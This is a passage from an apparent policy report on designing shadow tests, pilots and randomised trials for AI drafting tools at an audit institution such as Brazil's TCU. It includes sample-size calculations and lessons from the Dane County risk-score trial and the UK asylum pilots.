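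*Artificial intelligence in context* (2025) explains that such a test can also show whether the system fits into existing software and keeps data secure. At TCU, the test would include cases with unreadable scans, missing annexes or newly amended statutes, which a tidy set of closed cases can leave out. The results may not hold for other institutions, such as a state court of accounts, whose files differ from TCU's. A researcher quoted in Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* similarly warns that a tool may work in one hospital but fail in another.

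There is little agreed method to copy. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 such studies published between 2015 and 2025, with widely varying terms and procedures, and no formal guidelines. An audit institution would need its own rules, including one for when the system finds a sound allegation that the auditor has missed and a researcher notices before the ruling. Staying silent would protect the test but might cause a party to lose the case. The researcher should be able to alert the rapporteur, and then count that case separately.

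### How many clean cases are enough?

Suppose that a test of 122 cases, the size of INACIA's, had found no serious error. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of *n* clean cases in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. With 95% confidence, the testers can rule out any rate that would make such a run less than 5% likely. The highest rate they cannot rule out is roughly 3/*n*, a shortcut called the rule of three:

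3 / 122 ≈ 2.5%

At that rate, about 50 of 2,000 complaints a year would contain a serious error. To rule out a rate above 0.5%, or ten complaints a year, the testers need 3/0.005 = 600 cases with no serious errors. TCU receives about 400 procurement complaints a year, so a shadow test limited to those would take 18 months.

Even a good system can fail this test. One with a true error rate of 0.1%, a fifth of the limit, has only a 55% chance of getting through 600 cases without an error. Allowing one error makes the test fairer, but the testers then need about 950 cases to rule out an error rate of 0.5%. They should choose between these rules beforehand, or they will be tempted to explain away the first error they find.

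The calculation also assumes that the checkers notice every serious error. If they notice 80% of them, finding none in 600 cases rules out only serious error rates above about 0.6%.

### A pilot with volunteers

A pilot shows what auditors do with the drafts, but volunteers may be keener or more skilled than their colleagues. *Assessing Generative AI value in a public sector context* (2025) describes how this affected an experiment at the Central Bank of Ireland. The bank invited all staff and mostly let participants choose between a document task and a data task. The data task attracted technical staff, which may explain why even the group without AI scored well.

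The UK government's asylum pilots show how selecting output can also distort results. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) reports that officials who received AI summaries spent 23 minutes (32%) less than a comparison group reviewing interview transcripts. A sample of their decisions was of similar quality. But the Home Office chose the units because they were available, and officials logged their own times.

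Specialists had also checked every summary beforehand and removed the 9% that were inaccurate or incomplete, so the results apply to summaries that had already passed a check. An office would have to either keep the check and subtract the specialists' time from the 23 minutes, or drop it and let its officials receive the faulty summaries too.

None of the officials interviewed thought that the summaries had influenced their decisions. This is weak evidence that the summaries had no influence, because people affected by automation bias may not notice it. A pilot can reveal confusing screens and missing source links, but measuring influence requires a comparison between similar groups.

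### Random assignment

If auditors use the system on randomly chosen cases and handle the rest without it, the two groups of cases should be similar in difficulty. A difference in results that is too large to be a coincidence is then probably due to the system.

Suppose that an instruction takes 30 hours on average and TCU wants to detect a fall to 24, the 20% saving it originally hoped for. If the standard deviation is 15 hours, the number of cases needed in each group is:

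2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 15² / (30 − 24)² ≈ 98

The 1.96 sets the confidence level at 95%, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting the saving if it is real. TCU could collect the roughly 200 cases from about six months of procurement complaints.

Detecting a rise in errors takes far more cases than measuring time saved. If 4% of signed instructions contain a serious error without the system, a trial would need about 1,860 cases per group to detect a rise to 6%, which is more than nine years of TCU's procurement complaints. Detecting a rise to 10% would take about 280 per group. A trial designed to measure time could show a 20% saving and miss a 50% increase in serious errors.

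TCU could run a joint trial with other courts of accounts to get more cases. It could also plant errors in drafts, as described earlier, to measure how many its auditors catch without waiting for rare errors to occur.

### The Dane County trial

Before language models were widely available, Dane County in Wisconsin ran a randomised trial of the Public Safety Assessment, a software tool for judges. The tool uses an arrested person's age and criminal record to score the risk that they will miss a court date or commit a new crime if released. A second formula combines the scores with local policy and recommends either release on a signed promise to return or cash bail.

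*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes how the trial assigned cases. A clerk numbered them in order of arrival, and staff gave the judge the scores and the recommendation only if the last digit was even. Prosecutors could not manipulate the numbers. Harvard's ethics board approved the trial, which assigned cases from mid-2017 to the end of 2019 and followed each for two years.

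The first analysis covered 1,891 cases. Judges released 705 people without cash bail in each group, which together make up about three quarters of the cases. New crimes followed in 27.3% of cases with the scores and 28.0% of cases without them. Even with this many cases, the 95% interval for the difference runs from a fall of 4.7 percentage points to a rise of 3.4, so the early data could not rule out a modest benefit or a modest harm.

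Danser, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, report the final results of this randomised trial of risk scores. The scores changed decisions. Among people who scored five out of six for new crime, release without cash bail fell from 58% to 45%. But new crimes, missed court dates, days in jail and racial fairness did not change significantly. The researchers' best guesses at explanations are that the scores predicted behaviour poorly and that bail made a difference to only about 5% of those arrested.

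Auditors may follow the proposals in a system's drafts without improving the rulings, so a trial has to measure more than how often auditors follow the proposals. TCU should also estimate beforehand how many rulings a better instruction could change. If judges would rule the same way in most cases whatever the instruction said, a small trial would probably find no effect on rulings.

In the memo *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*, Clark-Bernhardt (2019) announced that staff in Dane County would supply PSA scores for all eligible defendants in custody from 3 January 2020. The final report on the trial, which found no benefit, came four years later. An institution should decide before a trial whether to withdraw, continue or extend the system while researchers analyse the data.

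When a judge imposes bail, nobody can observe what the person would have done if released without it. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) show in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* that researchers can randomly assign whether judges see risk scores and estimate the difference between their error rates with and without the scores, though not either rate. They found that the scores did not significantly improve judges' decisions. Decisions based on the scores alone or made by a language model alone were worse than the judge's.

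TCU has a similar gap in its evidence. If it refuses to admit a complaint, it may never learn whether the allegation was true. It could investigate a random sample of refused complaints to find out how many had merit.

### Assigning cases or auditors

If a trial randomly assigns individual cases, the same auditor works with the system on some cases and without it on others. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, argue that this can distort the result. Suppose a judge starts following a score only after seeing it in more than 60% of cases. A trial that shows the score in half of the cases would find no effect, even though showing it in every case would change many decisions. Raji and Liu use mathematical models and simulations based on the Dane County data to show that this could happen, but they don't show that it has.

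Behaviour can also change with experience. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, divide the effect of a system into two parts:

effect after long use = effect at first use + effect of habituation

A system might at first prevent three serious errors per 100 instructions, but later cause four per 100 as auditors become less careful. A short trial would show an improvement, but after long use there would be one more error per 100 than without the system. Of the 274 randomised trials that Wang and Baiocchi reviewed, only 51 dealt with such changes.

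Wang and Baiocchi propose assigning people, instead of cases, to different schedules for using the system. Some always have it, some never do, some start at different times, and some stop at different times. Those who stop show whether people have lost skills by relying on it. The method was designed for tools that recommend a single decision, so an institution would have to adapt it to test a system that writes long drafts.

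Assigning auditors rather than individual cases to the trial groups requires more cases, because cases handled by the same person tend to be alike. If each auditor handles ten cases and a tenth of the variation in hours comes from differences between auditors, the trial needs 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9 times as many cases. The earlier figure of 98 per group rises to about 190. A trial of that size is still feasible at TCU, and assigning auditors better shows what would happen if every auditor had the system.

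A trial should also keep related cases in the same group. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports a later trial of the same risk scores in Utah, which assigned defendants instead of cases to groups, so that someone arrested twice stayed in the same group. The analysis covers 9,855 first arrests. The Utah judges decided from written files without a hearing, so their work resembles an auditor's more than the Dane County judges' work does. TCU could similarly put all complaints about one tender in the same group.

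### Trials of language models

The Pakistani trial of JudgeGPT is the main randomised trial of a language model in live court work. The control group also received training, so a difference between the groups would not simply reflect the attention that judges received. Judges with access and specific training logged in about 56 more times than the control group, while those with access and only the general course logged in about ten more times. An institution that adopted the tool without the specific training might therefore see little effect.

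The court records counted resolved cases only by district, so Mehmood and colleagues had to compare districts with larger and smaller shares of trained judges, which is less direct than comparing the judges themselves. TCU could avoid this problem by ensuring, before a trial starts, that its case system records hours, corrections and outcomes for each case.

The Los Angeles trial used closed cases, so it put no party at risk. A trial on closed cases would be a useful step between a volunteer pilot and random assignment of live cases. It can show whether reviewers catch errors, but not how they behave when they are busy and their decision affects a live case.

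There is no known randomised trial of a drafting system at an audit institution. Some judges would welcome more evidence. Law Gazette reports on a study that used focus groups with 12 judges, five of them from the Supreme Court, and that proposes a randomised trial of AI.

### Extending the system and replacing the model

After a successful trial, the institution can extend the system to one unit at a time, in random order, and compare the units that have it with those still waiting. Once every unit has it, the institution can still handle a small share of cases without it and continue to recheck a sample of accepted drafts.

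This monitoring should be ready before the extension begins. In *Asylum* (Norris, 2026), an answer to a parliamentary question, a British minister said that the asylum summary tool became operational on 27 April 2026. The minister said that regular quality checks cover whether officials considered all the documents, but that the approach to ongoing evaluation of the tool itself was still "being set out".

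If a supplier replaces the model halfway through a trial, the results mix two systems. Suppose each model handles half the cases, and the rate of serious errors falls from 8% to 2% after the change. The trial would report 5%, which is not the error rate of either model. Random assignment still allows a fair comparison within each period, but each period has fewer cases, so its result is less certain.

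The contract should therefore keep the model fixed throughout the trial. If the model has to change partway through, the institution should analyse the results from before and after the change separately. It should also rerun the closed cases on the new version and put it through a short shadow test before auditors use it. Even if the model stays fixed, it may be outdated by the end of a long trial. The findings about training and review are more likely to apply to the next version than the error rates are, so the institution must repeat the early stages of testing but may not need a full new trial.

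### Is it fair to experiment on the parties?

People who bring a case to a court or an audit institution usually cannot take it elsewhere, and they may object if a lottery determines whether a language model helps draft the analysis. Two firms with similar complaints could be treated differently for a reason unrelated to either complaint.

One reply is that using an untested system is also an experiment on the parties, but without a set limit on errors or a planned comparison. A court that gives a drafting system to every judge exposes more people to the system's faults than a court that first uses it in half of its cases. Chance already affects cases, since a complaint may go to a more or less careful auditor.

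A trial is better than untested use, but the institution could also keep working as before. A trial is therefore justified only if the system has a realistic prospect of improving the work and it is uncertain which way of working is better. If shadow mode showed that the drafts often left out a party's defence, assigning live cases to the system would be wrong. If the earlier stages showed that auditors made far fewer errors with the system, withholding it would be hard to justify unless there was too little capacity for everyone.

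Consent is difficult to arrange. The Pakistani judges gave informed consent, and two ethics boards approved that trial. The Utah defendants did not know whether the judge in their case had seen the scores. Withholding this information keeps people from changing their behavior in response to the assignment, but it is harder to defend when the system produces a draft that could contain a false statement about a party. Letting parties opt out might remove the most contentious cases from the trial, but EU rules may require their consent anyway.

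A reasonable compromise is to announce the trial publicly, explain that any eligible case may fall into either group, and tell the parties afterwards which group their case was in so they can check the ruling with that in mind. The institution should exclude urgent measures and personal penalties at first, give an independent monitor the power to stop the trial, and reopen any case in which a recheck finds a serious error. A new hearing still takes the party's time and money, so the institution should pay for it.

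### What to publish

The institution should publish its error limits before the trial and the results afterwards, even if the system made no difference. The results should state the model's version, the dates, and how many cases the testers excluded and why. They should also include:

- **Errors by type and severity**, both in the drafts and in the signed texts. Much like the Los Angeles audit, TCU could separate errors that change the outcome, errors that change only part of the remedy, and errors of form.
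- **Overrides**, meaning how often auditors rejected or changed a proposal, and how often independent raters thought they were right to do so.
- **Time from opening the file to signing the text**, including the hours of any specialists who check the output first.
- **Reversals on appeal**, together with the number of appeals. Since reversals can take years, an institution needs other measures of quality in the meantime.
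- **Effects by type of party**, such as large and small firms, individuals, and people with and without lawyers.

The last of these matters because a system could help parties on average but harm those who argue badly. The Irish Times' *Research raises concerns about impact on justice systems of using AI* (2026) reports an experiment with real appeal cases, in which the quality of the legal arguments "significantly influenced" leading models. Good arguments should influence a decision, but a model may also favour a weak claim that a skilled lawyer has presented well.

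Testing for this requires more than changing names. Worledge and colleagues ran 155 debt cases through their assistant eight times each, using defendants' names associated with different races and genders. Average accuracy differed by less than one percentage point between groups. This suggests that names have little effect on accuracy for factual questions, but an institution would still need to compare professional and clumsy wording, as suggested earlier. The Home Office pilots were too small to test for differences between all the affected groups, so an institution that wants these figures has to plan for them when choosing how many cases to include.
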